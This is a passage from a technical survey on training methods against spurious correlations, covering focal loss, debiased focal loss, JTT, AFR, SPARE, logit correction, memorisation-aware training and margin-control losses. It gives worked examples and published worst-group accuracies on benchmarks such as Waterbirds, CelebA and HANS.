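Suppose a training set has 95 majority examples at p = 0.9 and 5 minority examples at p = 0.3. The lower half of the table shows the same data after the model has memorised the minority examples and reached p = 0.99 on them.

| Loss | Per majority example | Per minority example | Minority share of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.105 | 1.20 | 38% |
| Focal, γ = 2 | 0.00105 | 0.59 | 97% |
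| Cross-entropy, after memorisation | 0.105 | 0.010 | 0.5% |
| Focal, γ = 2, after memorisation | 0.00105 | 0.000001 | 0.005% |

Training follows the slope of the loss rather than its value, but the slopes show a similar pattern. Before memorisation, the minority contributes 27% of the total slope (with respect to the model's score) under cross-entropy and 93% under focal loss.

Once the model has memorised the minority examples, the loss no longer emphasises them and gives them even less weight than cross-entropy does. The focal loss factor (1 − p)^γ depends only on how well the model fits an example, so an example memorised from its noise gets the same tiny weight as one classified by the core feature. Large networks can memorise the whole minority, as ResNet-50 did on Waterbirds.

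On separable data, focal loss should not change the direction to which a linear classifier converges. At large margins, 1 − p and −log p are both close to e^(−margin), so focal loss is close to e^(−(γ+1)·margin), which is the tail of cross-entropy with every margin multiplied by γ + 1. The max-margin result of Soudry and colleagues relies on an exponential tail of this kind, so it should hold for every γ. Any benefit has to arise earlier in training or from the features that a neural network learns.

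### Experiments on language inference

Rajič and colleagues tested the idea on language inference, where the training data contain very few counterexamples to the sentence-structure rules in HANS. They trained BERT, a pretrained language model, and InferSent, an older recurrent network, on MultiNLI and on SNLI, a similar dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. They tried six values of γ, with five runs each, and used early stopping to keep the version of each model with the lowest validation loss. They also measured accuracy on a hard subset of the test data, the pairs that a simple classifier gets wrong when it sees only the hypothesis.

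The table gives the accuracy (%) of BERT trained on MultiNLI. The last two columns give the HANS accuracy separately for each correct answer, averaged over the three rules.

| γ | MultiNLI | Hard subset | HANS | HANS: entailed | HANS: not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cross-entropy) | 83.8 | 76.1 | 52.2 | 99.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 83.8 | 76.1 | 52.8 | 99.4 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 53.6 | 99.2 | 8.0 |
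| 2 | 83.4 | 75.3 | 54.9 | 98.6 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 82.7 | 74.4 | 59.5 | 92.0 | 27.1 |
| 10 | 81.8 | 73.5 | 56.2 | 19.8 | 92.7 |

Accuracy on HANS rose from 52.2% to 59.5% at γ = 5, while accuracy on MultiNLI and its hard subset fell. The fall on the hard subset is difficult to reconcile with the theory, because that subset consists of pairs on which another shortcut, relying on the wording of the hypothesis, fails.

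At γ = 5, BERT answered "not entailed" for 27% of the pairs where that was correct and 8% of those where it was wrong, so it had learned to tell some of them apart. At γ = 10, the figures were 93% and 80%, so it had mostly switched from one blanket answer to the other. InferSent's accuracy rose less, from 50.7% to 53.2% at γ = 5. It answered "not entailed" for 29% of the pairs where that was correct and 23% of those where it was wrong, so most of the change was a general shift towards that answer. The models trained on SNLI also did best on HANS at γ = 5, where BERT rose from 58.1% to 63.3% and InferSent from 50.6% to 52.5%.

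A high γ also makes a model less confident. With γ = 10, the loss is below 0.001 when the correct label has a probability of 0.5, so raising that probability further barely reduces the loss. Rajič and colleagues found that BERT's probabilities for the correct label clustered around 0.5 at this setting.

They next added HANS examples to the MultiNLI training set. With 1,000 of them, cross-entropy reached 94.2% on HANS, while focal loss reached 88.2% at γ = 1, 82.7% at γ = 2 and 67.6% at γ = 5. With 100 examples, cross-entropy and focal loss at γ = 5 were about equal, at 60.8% and 61.5%.

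According to the argument, focal loss should help in a situation close to this one. The 1,000 added examples made up less than 1% of the training data, and half of HANS consists of counterexamples to the rules, which focal loss should have emphasised. Instead, BERT learned less from the added examples as the emphasis increased. The gain in the first experiment therefore probably did not come from extra weight on counterexamples. Rajič and colleagues attribute it to a general regularising effect. The poorer result in the second experiment may have occurred because HANS pairs follow a limited set of templates, which BERT can learn quickly. Focal loss would then give these pairs little weight and give more to pairs that remained hard, such as ambiguous or mislabelled ones in MultiNLI.

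The choice of when to stop training mattered more than the choice of loss. Without early stopping, BERT scored 64.8% on HANS with cross-entropy and 65.2% with the best focal loss (γ = 0.5), each with a standard deviation of about one point. Even this comparison favoured focal loss, because Rajič and colleagues chose γ by its score on HANS. Training for longer raised the cross-entropy score by 12.6 points, whereas switching to focal loss under early stopping had raised it by 7.3. Much of the apparent benefit of focal loss may therefore have come from partly compensating for stopping too soon.

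Ordinary validation data could not have revealed this. Rajič and colleagues used validation loss on MultiNLI for early stopping, and accuracy on MultiNLI was highest with γ at or near 0. Choosing γ well requires examples on which the shortcut fails. Object detection does not have this problem, because its test images contain as much empty background as its training images. For language inference, training with cross-entropy on 1,000 examples where the shortcut fails would work much better than using them to tune γ.

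### Taking difficulty from a second model

The weight in focal loss fades as the model fits its minority examples. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, avoid this by taking the weight from a second model that can use only the shortcut. Their debiased focal loss is

−(1 − p_b)^γ · log p_m

where p_b is the second model's probability for the correct label and p_m is the main model's. In the worked example, suppose the second model stays at 0.9 on the majority and 0.3 on the minority while the main model reaches 0.99 on everything. The minority still accounts for 72% of the loss. Fixed weights do not change the max-margin classifier that a linear model eventually reaches, but fine-tuning a language model usually stops long before that point.

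For HANS, the second model received features such as whether every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. With γ = 2, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 61.9% to 69.3%, and its accuracy on MultiNLI fell by about half a point. Rajič and colleagues obtained a higher HANS baseline of 64.8% without early stopping. The gain against that baseline is about 4.5 points, still far more than plain focal loss achieved.

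The method depends on the second model capturing the right shortcut. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gave it only the hypothesis, the main model improved by 1.4 points on hard MultiNLI examples but did about a point worse on HANS. Combining both kinds of second model improved both scores. Accuracy can also fall much further with a weaker main model. InferSent trained on SNLI gained 4.1 points on the hard examples but lost 10.7 on the ordinary test set.

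Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, also tried a second model that needs no description of the shortcut, TinyBERT, which is so small that it tends to learn only simple patterns. On the HANS pairs that share all their words but are not entailed, BERT's accuracy rose from 38.9% to 75.3%. A model could also raise this accuracy by answering "not entailed" more often, so the gain is weaker evidence than a gain on all of HANS would be.

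Their main finding is that debiased focal loss made the shortcut easier to detect in BERT's internal features. They trained a linear probe, which is a linear classifier on the model's fixed features, to detect whether all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. Its accuracy was 88.8% for ordinary BERT and 93.6% for the version trained with debiased focal loss. By a second measure, which also accounts for how much data the probe needs, the shortcut became steadily easier to detect as γ increased from 1 to 4. The loss made BERT's answers less dependent on the shortcut but did not remove it from the features, so a new classifier trained on those features could learn it again.

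*BLIND* (2022) adapts debiased focal loss to social bias. It trains a second model to detect signs of bias from the main model's encoding of the text, rather than to perform the main task. One version does this without demographic labels.

Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (2023), in *Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias*, train the second model on the same images as the main one and use its loss to make it biased. They multiply each example's cross-entropy gradient by p^q, with q between 0 and 1, so the second model learns mostly from examples it already gets right. They then weight each example by (1 − p_b)^q when training the main model. The method assumes that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the core feature.

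They tested the method on a version of Colored MNIST in which the colour contradicts the digit in 0.5% to 20% of the training images. The figures are accuracies (%) on a test set without the colour bias.

| Conflicting training images | Ordinary training | Weight from a biased model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 43.7 | 71.6 |
| 1% | 59.4 | 80.0 |
| 2% | 73.3 | 83.8 |
| 5% | 85.5 | 86.1 |
| 10% | 91.2 | 85.4 |
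| 20% | 94.9 | 85.2 |

The method helped greatly when conflicting images were rare and did harm when they were common. Vandenhirtz and colleagues suggest that colour was no longer the easier feature in the last two rows. The second model may then have learned the digit as well, in which case the weighting would suppress useful examples. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, where the spurious feature is the type of corruption, the method outperformed ordinary training with up to 10% conflicting images and roughly matched it at 20%. The full method also trains an image generator alongside the classifiers, so the weighting may not account for the whole difference from ordinary training.

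### Focal loss as a baseline in 2026

Researchers still compare plain focal loss with other methods for group robustness. In *AIA²*, Rao, Han and Huang (2026) compared it on five text datasets with their own method, which finds clusters of texts where some labels are scarce and has a language model write more examples, starting from those with the highest loss. For focal loss, they set γ to 2 and added weights to balance the classes.

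With DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, as the classifier, focal loss scored between 1.4 and 3.4 points below AIA² on the worst group of each dataset. Group DRO, which uses group labels during training, beat focal loss by 0.6 to 2 points on four of the five datasets, but most of these gaps are no larger than the variation between runs.

The ranking also depends on the underlying network. When Rao and colleagues switched to ModernBERT, focal loss matched AIA² on the worst group in two of the three classification datasets, at 78.2% on business reviews and 54.8% on hate speech. It remained far behind on the two datasets for finding names in text, scoring 33.3% against AIA²'s 43.6% on one of them.

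Rao and colleagues omit plain cross-entropy from their main comparison, so it cannot show whether focal loss helped. Unlike Waterbirds, they define groups by company, disaster, target community or source, and a text from a small group need not contain any cue that points to the wrong label. The results are therefore better evidence about uneven data than about spurious features.

### When examples are hard because their labels are wrong

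An example can also have a high loss because its label is wrong. To protect against such examples, statisticians have long used robust losses, which reduce the influence of large errors. Lin and colleagues point out that focal loss does the opposite, increasing the relative influence of large errors.

Suppose that 5 of the 95 majority examples in the worked example have the wrong label. The model is still 90% confident in the true answer, so it gives the recorded label a probability of 0.1. Under cross-entropy, these 5 examples make up 43% of the total loss and the 5 minority examples make up 22%. Focal loss with γ = 2 gives nearly all of the extra emphasis to the mislabelled examples, raising their share to 75% and the minority examples' share to only 24%.

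In a dataset like Waterbirds, even a modest error rate would produce more mislabelled examples than there are minority examples. If 10% of the training labels were flipped at random, about 456 of the 4,555 majority images would have a label that contradicts their background, and about 216 of the 240 minority images would keep their correct label. About two-thirds of the images whose label contradicts their background would then be mislabelled.

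In *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that on Waterbirds and CelebA, 10% label noise was enough to impair methods that emphasise high-loss examples, including Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to a first model's mistakes. They also proved, for a simple linear problem, that high-loss examples are mislabelled more often than the data as a whole.

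Oh and colleagues propose selecting examples by the model's uncertainty instead, measured by the entropy of its predictions, which is highest when the model gives all labels equal probability. Entropy depends on the prediction, not the recorded label, so in the worked example a mislabelled majority image has the same low entropy (0.33) as any other majority image, while a minority image at p = 0.3 has an entropy of 0.61. In the linear problem, high-entropy examples are no more likely than average to be mislabelled. The method can fail if a neural network memorises wrong labels or is overconfident on minority examples, so they train the selecting model with a noise-resistant loss and further measures against overconfidence.

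Label errors within the minority groups cause a different problem. A waterbird on land mislabelled "landbird" has a label that matches its background, so it looks like an easy example and reinforces the spurious feature. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, report that label noise concentrated in minority groups substantially degrades even a method designed to correct labels. Their alternative gives more weight to training examples, regardless of their loss, when their features resemble those of validation examples that have the same label and come mainly from minority groups. This requires a validation set with clean labels and known groups.

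Research on noisy labels usually assumes the reverse, that examples with a small loss are the trustworthy ones, and many methods discard the rest. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) notes that some correctly labelled but difficult examples have losses similar to those of mislabelled ones. But during training, the model's confidence in the recorded label tends to rise faster than its confidence in the other labels for correctly labelled examples, but not for mislabelled ones.

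## Can a model's own mistakes show which examples to emphasise?

A classifier that relies on the background in Waterbirds makes its mistakes mainly on the minority groups, so a list of its mistakes is a rough list of minority examples. Several methods use such a list in place of group labels. They train a first model that relies on the spurious feature, treat the examples it misclassifies as the minority, and then train a second model to do well on them. Debiased focal loss works in a similar way, but its first model usually needs a description of the shortcut. Later methods train a biased first model from the training data alone.

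### Learning from Failure

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) begins by examining when a spurious feature does harm. The researchers coloured handwritten digits so that each digit had its own colour in 99% of the training images. A network trained to recognise the digit scored only 50.3% on test images where digit and colour were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network trained without this correlation. A network trained to recognise the colour scored 99.97%, although the digit predicted the colour just as reliably in training. The correlation did harm only when the spurious feature was easier to learn. In that case, the loss on images with the usual colour quickly fell almost to zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose at first and fell only later.

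Their method trains two networks at the same time and exaggerates this early behaviour in one of them. The biased network minimises generalised cross-entropy:

GCE = (1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the probability of the correct label and q lies between 0 and 1. When q is close to 0, the loss is nearly ordinary cross-entropy. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018) introduced this loss for data with wrong labels. The loss's gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q, the factor that Vandenhirtz and colleagues also use. Under cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the model's score is about ten times as large for an example at p = 0.01 as for one at p = 0.9. With q = 0.7, it is less than half as large. The biased network therefore learns mostly from examples it already finds easy, which tend to be those where the spurious feature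 predicts the correct label.

The main network minimises cross-entropy with a weight on each example:

weight = L_b / (L_b + L_m)

L_b is the biased network's loss on the example and L_m is the main network's. Suppose that early in training the main network gives each of two labels a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 0.69 on every example, while the biased network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on a majority example and 0.1 on a minority example. The weights are then 0.13 and 0.77, so the minority example counts nearly six times as much.

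When colour matched the digit in 99.5% of training images, this raised accuracy on unbiased test images from 35.3% to 63.4%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 17.9% to 31.7%. Group DRO, which had the group labels, reached 59.7% on the coloured digits and 29.3% on Corrupted CIFAR-10.

The benefit depended on generalised cross-entropy. With a 99% colour correlation, the full method scored 74.0%, but a version whose biased network used ordinary cross-entropy scored 49.9%, no better than ordinary training. A network trained with ordinary cross-entropy learned enough about digits to classify about half of the exceptions correctly, so its losses did not reliably identify them.

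### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a simpler procedure, known as JTT. They train a network with ERM for a limited number of epochs (passes through the training data) and collect the training examples it misclassifies into an error set. They then train a new network on all the data, with each example in the error set repeated λ times:

loss = λ · (sum of losses over the error set) + (sum of losses over all other examples)

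Training of the first network has to stop at the right time. If it continues for too long, the network memorises the minority examples and the error set shrinks to nothing. On Waterbirds, stopping after 40 to 60 epochs worked well.

Across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over ERM and closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. Average accuracy fell by about 4 points.

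The published proportions for Waterbirds imply an error set of about 256 images. The last column below shows the effect of repeating those images with an illustrative λ of 20.

| Group | Training images | In the error set (approx.) | Images after repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 987 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 68 | 1,476 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 135 | 3,622 |
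| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,574 |

The background alone gives the right label for 95% of images in the original data and about 75% after repetition. But the error set misses nearly two-thirds of the landbirds on water, a minority group, and more than half of it consists of waterbirds on water, where the background gives the right label.

Liu and colleagues suggest that these majority images are in the error set because the first network tends to predict "landbird", as waterbirds make up only 23% of the training set. Removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of JTT's success comes from balancing the two labels. Replacing every image in the original error set with a random one from the same group barely changed worst-group accuracy, at 86.0%, so the mix of groups matters much more than which images the network misclassified.

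The error set also works best if it stays fixed for a long time. Recomputing it from the second network's errors every 10 or 20 epochs gave worst-group accuracies of 77.1% and 72.1%, compared with 88.6% when recomputing it every 50 epochs. Focal loss updates its emphasis at every step, which may be one reason it is less effective against spurious features.

### When do early mistakes identify the minority?

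These methods assume that a network misclassifies the minority early in training. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for this in an idealised model of a very wide network. One part of the network processes the core feature, which has strength β_c, and a separate part processes the spurious feature, which has strength β_s. A fraction α of the examples belongs to the majority. At the start of training, the expected margins grow at these rates:

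majority: β_c/2 + β_s(2α − 1)/2

minority: β_c/2 − β_s(2α − 1)/2

The factor 2α − 1 appears because majority and minority examples push the spurious part of the network in opposite directions, which leaves a net push of α − (1 − α). The network learns the spurious feature faster than the core feature if and only if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

With α = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, 2α − 1 is 0.9, so the spurious feature must be more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as strong as the core feature to dominate early training. The threshold rises as the correlation weakens, reaching 2 when α is 0.75 and 5 when α is 0.6.

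Suppose β_c = 1, β_s = 2 and α = 0.95. The majority's margin grows at a rate of 1.4 while the minority's falls at a rate of 0.4, so the network starts to misclassify minority examples. Their loss rises above log 2 ≈ 0.69, the loss at a margin of zero. This agrees with the early rise that Nam and colleagues observed.

If β_s is only 1.05, the minority's margin grows at about +0.03. The network still relies on the spurious feature for nearly half of its output on majority examples, but it no longer misclassifies the minority, so its errors no longer identify those examples. The result covers only an initial period of unspecified length, and the simplest version assumes that every example has equally strong features. Real images vary, and a bird that is hard to recognise can be misclassified on any background.

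Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, obtained a similar result for a two-layer network trained with squared error. Their inputs are the sum of a core feature, a spurious feature and random noise. They prove that early in training the contribution of each feature to the output grows linearly with time:

- The core feature's contribution is proportional to its squared length multiplied by the share of examples in the class.
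- The spurious feature's contribution is proportional to its squared length multiplied by the difference between how often it occurs in that class and in the other one, as shares of the whole dataset.

With two classes of equal size, these shares are 1/2 and (2α − 1)/2. If strength means squared length, the spurious feature dominates under the same condition as before.

Yang and colleagues also prove that the network's output at this stage nearly separates majority from minority examples. This can hold even if the network classifies both groups correctly. The core feature raises the output equally for every example in a class, so the gap between groups depends only on the spurious feature, and it must exceed the noise for the groups to be separable. In the example with β_s = 1.05, the majority's margin grows at 0.97 and the minority's at 0.03. Clustering the outputs could therefore find a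 minority that counting mistakes would miss.

A second theorem describes the network slightly later in training, when its linear approximation has converged. If the spurious feature has a much lower noise-to-size ratio than the core feature, the output on majority examples depends almost entirely on the spurious feature. If the ratio is ten times lower, the core feature contributes at most about 0.14 to an output whose target is ±1, apart from small correction terms.

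Yang and colleagues turned the first result into a method called SPARE, which clusters the network's outputs within each class after the first epoch or two and then samples small clusters more often. It found minority examples more accurately than JTT. Its lead in worst-group accuracy was largest on UrbanCars (76.9%, compared with JTT's 55.8%), where both the background and a nearby object are spurious features. Yang and colleagues attribute JTT's lower score to the small size of the minority it finds. JTT has to give those examples a large weight, which can strengthen a second spurious correlation among them.

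On a subset of ImageNet, SPARE's clusters revealed that a network associated green leaves with insects. SPARE raised accuracy on the minority group of frogs from 80.8% to 92.3%. JTT matched this but lowered accuracy on the minority group of insects from 91.7% to 75.0%.

Fazla and Hashemi's experiments give further evidence that difficulty is an unreliable sign that an example belongs to a minority group. They trained networks on the 10% of examples with the highest EL2N score, a standard measure of the size of a model's errors. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.1%, compared with 81.2% for class-balanced training on all the data. But on UrbanCars-B it was 28.5%, compared with 66.0% for class-balanced training, and on MetaShift, another image dataset, it was 35.2%, compared with 73.2%.

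### Mistakes on held-out examples

An ordinary network that has memorised its training set still makes mistakes on new minority examples. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, use these mistakes, so they do not need to stop the first model early or make it more biased. Their method, AFR, trains a network with ERM on 80% of the training data. It then retrains only the last layer on the other 20%, with this weight on each example:

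weight ∝ β_y · e^(−γp)

Here p is the first model's probability for the correct label, γ controls the emphasis on poorly predicted examples, and β_y is one divided by the number of examples with label y. With γ = 4.4, an example with p = 0.3 gets 14 times the weight of an example with the same label and p = 0.9. A penalty keeps the new last layer close to the old one.

On Waterbirds, this value of γ gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, fairly close to equal shares. Worst-group accuracy reached 90.4% and stayed well above ERM's for every γ from 0 to 30. Even γ = 0, which balances only the labels, improved it significantly.

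AFR's developers also tested it on chest X-rays from two sources, with the source as the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy rose from 4.4% to 56.0%, but average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 70.1%.

No value of γ balanced the groups on CelebA. The group with the second-lowest accuracy was 14 times as large as the worst group, so it received most of the extra weight. Qiu and colleagues then trained a neural network to find the best weights from the first model's predictions and the true class labels, but it could not balance the groups either. Retraining the last layer with true group labels reached 86% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 82.0% for AFR. The shortfall therefore came from the limited information in the predictions, and a better formula for the weights would not have removed it.

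### Why example weights can lose their effect

Finding the minority is of little use if the extra weight on it has no effect. As Sagawa and colleagues showed, a linear model that can fit every example reaches the same max-margin classifier with or without such weights. At large margins, cross-entropy is close to e^(−margin), so an example with weight k has a loss of about

k · e^(−margin) = e^(−(margin − log k))

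A weight of 20 therefore acts like reducing the example's margin by log 20 ≈ 3.0. This matters a great deal when margins are around 5, but hardly at all when they are in the hundreds. On separable data the margins grow without limit, so the effect eventually disappears.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether neural networks behave the same way. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using class weights that favoured one class by a factor of up to 256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks called dogs. After 1,000 epochs, that number no longer clearly depended on the weight for most of the weights tried. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on a test image's label 82% of the time on average, about as often as networks that differed only in their random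 starting point (78%).

The effect of weighting can take a long time to disappear. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, the predictions of models trained with extreme class weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. These experiments weighted whole classes instead of groups, so they do not directly measure reliance on a spurious feature, but they show that the max-margin argument carries over to nonlinear networks. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later explained the finding theoretically.

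One response is to stop training before the weights lose their effect. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes later theoretical work in which weights can still influence how well a model generalises when training runs for a finite number of steps. Another response is to penalise large parameters, which stops the margins from growing without limit. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, such a penalty restored some of the weights' effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals, also preserved some of the effect, but they could not establish why.

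JTT relies on early stopping and penalties. When Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues chose its settings by average accuracy, they typically got weaker penalties and longer training, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%.

Removing majority examples avoids the problem because it changes which examples the classifier has to separate, but it leaves less training data. Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples had a lasting effect on predictions, whereas weighting did not, which is consistent with Sagawa and colleagues' results on CelebA.

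A third response changes the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes losses with polynomial tails, which fall like a power of the margin instead of exponentially. If the loss at large margins is 1/margin, its slope has size 1/margin². An example with weight 20 then has the same slope as an unweighted one when its margin is √20, or about 4.5, times as large. This ratio stays the same however large the margins become, whereas under cross-entropy the two margins differ by a fixed 3.0, which becomes negligible as they grow. With the polynomial loss, the weights can therefore still change the final classifier, even if the model fits every example.

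### Shifting the logits

Logits are the scores that a network turns into probabilities, with one score for each label. Instead of multiplying an example's loss by a weight, some methods add a correction to its logits during training and remove it at test time. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction*, add log P(y, a) to the logit for each label y, where a is the example's value of the spurious feature and P(y, a) is the share of the training data in that group. With two labels, the loss becomes

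log(1 + e^(−margin + s)), where s = log(P(other label, a) / P(correct label, a))

For a waterbird on land, s = log(3,498/56) = 4.13. If the network gives this image a margin of 2, the correction raises its loss from 0.13 to 2.25, and the corrected prediction is right only if the margin exceeds 4.13. For a landbird on land, s is −4.13, and a margin of 2 gives a loss of only 0.002. The correction already accounts for the association between background and label, so learning it does less to reduce the loss. Liu, Zhang and colleagues prove that the ideal solution maximises the average of the group accuracies, provided that the input determines the spurious feature's value with certainty.

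Since the group labels are unknown, a second network trained with generalised cross-entropy estimates them. If it predicts "landbird", the method assumes the background is land. The full method also blends minority images with majority images that have the same label, to make the minority images more varied.

One experiment tested these two components separately and together on bFFHQ, a set of faces labelled young or old, with gender as the spurious feature and 0.5% of examples in the minority. Accuracy on the minority was 56.9% with ordinary training, 63.2% with blending alone, 66.5% with the logit correction alone and 69.7% with both. Learning from Failure, which uses a similar pair of networks but weights the examples, scored 62.2%.

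Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that the correction, unlike a weight, reduces geometric skew because it requires larger margins on minority examples. This cannot hold for a linear classifier trained indefinitely on separable data. At large margins, the loss with a shift of s is close to e^s · e^(−margin), which is the same as weighting the example by e^s. A fixed shift of 4.13 is then equivalent to a weight of 62, and its effect fades as training continues, just as the weight's does.

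Weighting and shifting the loss differ more when margins are small. At a margin of 0, an example with a weight of 62 has 31 times the maximum pull of an unweighted example, while the pull from a shifted loss never exceeds that maximum. A shift may therefore make training more stable, and it keeps the pull near its maximum until the margin approaches s.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, use a similar shift in memorisation-aware training (MAT). In a simulated example much like the one from Puli and colleagues, ERM failed only when the inputs contained noise that it could use to memorise the exceptions, while MAT succeeded with or without this noise.

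A model's predictions on its own training data are a poor guide to what it has memorised, so MAT uses predictions on held-out data. Two networks each train on a random half of the data and make predictions for the other half, as in the environment-discovery method XRM. The main network then minimises

cross-entropy(softmax(f(x) + log p_h(x)), y)

Here f(x) is the main network's list of logits, which softmax turns into probabilities. The list p_h(x) gives the held-out probability of each label, adjusted for how often the held-out predictions match the true labels.

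Suppose the held-out network is given an image of a waterbird on land and assigns "landbird" a probability of 0.9, and that 95% of its predictions are right for each label. The adjusted probability of "landbird" is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, which leaves 0.14 for "waterbird". If the main network's logits are all zero, the loss on this image is −log 0.14 = 1.97. For a landbird on land with the same held-out prediction, the loss is 0.15. Learning the background would do little to reduce the remaining loss, but learning to recognise the bird would reduce it on both images.

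The table gives published worst-group accuracies (%) for the methods in this section. The figures for ERM, Learning from Failure, JTT and group DRO come from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, and the others come from the papers that introduced those methods.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
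| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| AFR | 90.4 | 82.0 | 73.4 | 68.7 |
| SPARE | 91.6 | 90.3 | – | – |
| Logit Correction | 90.5 | 88.1 | – | 70.3 |
| MAT | 88.1 | 90.5 | 74.6 | 74.0 |
| Group DRO (uses group labels) | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Small differences between rows mean little because baselines vary between papers. Bayat and colleagues report 69.5% for ERM on CivilComments, so MAT's gain there is 4.5 points, not the 16.6 the table suggests. They also report 86.5% for group DRO on Waterbirds, nearly five points below the figure above.

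The later methods differ most clearly on CelebA, where JTT and AFR score 81% to 82% and SPARE, Logit Correction and MAT score 88% to 91%. Qiu and colleagues' analysis suggests that this gap may arise because an ordinary model's predictions do not contain enough information to balance the CelebA groups. SPARE uses a network's outputs after a single epoch on this dataset, and Logit Correction and MAT use networks trained to be biased, so the first models in these three methods may indicate gender more clearly.

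## Does keeping margins equal across examples help?

Methods that emphasise minority examples must first identify them. Puli and colleagues avoid this step with losses that push every example towards the same margin, whereas cross-entropy does not penalise unequal margins. A classifier that uses only a fully predictive core feature can give every example the same margin, but one that also uses the background gives the majority larger margins than the minority. For example, weights of 1 on the core feature and 0.9 on the background give margins of 1.9 for the majority and 0.1 for the minority.

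### When equal margins rule out the spurious feature

For their linear example, with its spurious feature of scale B, perfect core feature and noise, Puli and colleagues prove that equal margins rule out the spurious feature. Their Theorem 2 concerns n training examples with d dimensions, where d < n. If a linear classifier gives every training example the same positive margin b, then with probability 1

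w = (0, b, 0, …, 0)

If every example has the same margin, all the weight is on the core feature. When the noise has no weight, the majority's margin is w_core + B·w_spurious and the minority's is w_core − B·w_spurious, so they are equal only if w_spurious is zero. Weights on the noise could make up the difference on a few examples, but each example has different noise, and with more examples than weights, the probability that the same weights correct every margin exactly is zero. This holds for any scale B, so a large scale no longer gives the spurious feature an advantage. Whitening, which gives all features equal variance and removes the correlations between them, also takes away this advantage.

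The proof needs at least one minority example, because without one the two features are indistinguishable. It also relies on two assumptions that matter more in practice.

One assumption is that the core feature has the same strength in every example. Suppose instead that the bird always indicates the right label but its strength varies evenly between 0.1 and 1.9, because some birds are harder to see. The background is ±1 and agrees with the label 95% of the time. No linear classifier on these two features can make all the margins equal. The weights that bring the margins closest to 1, in average squared difference, are 0.41 on the bird and 0.53 on the background. This classifier is right on every majority example but on only about 35% of minority examples. With enough data, the max-margin classifier would ignore the background, because it has to classify the faintest birds in the minority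 correctly. Aiming for equal margins can therefore increase reliance on a spurious feature even when the core feature is fully predictive. A neural network may avoid this by learning a bird feature that responds equally to faint and clear birds.

The other assumption is that d < n. With more dimensions than examples, many classifiers have equal margins, and some use the spurious feature and rely on noise to make the margins equal. When a linear model starts from zero weights, gradient descent tends towards the equal-margin classifier with the smallest norm. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 training examples, 50 of them in the minority, with 5,000 dimensions and B = 10. In the smallest-norm classifier that gives every training example a margin of 1, the core feature contributes only about 0.05 to each margin, while the spurious feature adds or subtracts about 0.82. This classifier would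 misclassify nearly every new minority example.

Puli and colleagues acknowledge that equal margins do not determine a unique classifier in overparameterised models. Their theorem therefore gives no guarantee for large neural networks, where the evidence for the method is experimental.

### Four margin-control losses

Puli and colleagues test four losses that rise once the margin passes a threshold. Three are their own, and the fourth is spectral decoupling, an earlier method. In the table, m is the margin, ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)) is cross-entropy, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The numbers are for T = 1, u = 1 and λ = 0.1.

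| Loss | Formula | Margin with the lowest loss | Loss at that margin | Loss at a margin of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | ℓ(m) | none | – | 0.007 |
| σ-damp | ℓ(m·(1 − σ(m/T))) | 1.28 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| σ-stitch | ℓ(m) if m ≤ u, otherwise ℓ(2u − m) | 1.00 | 0.31 | 3.05 |
| marg-log | ℓ(m) + λ·log(1 + m²) | 2.65 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
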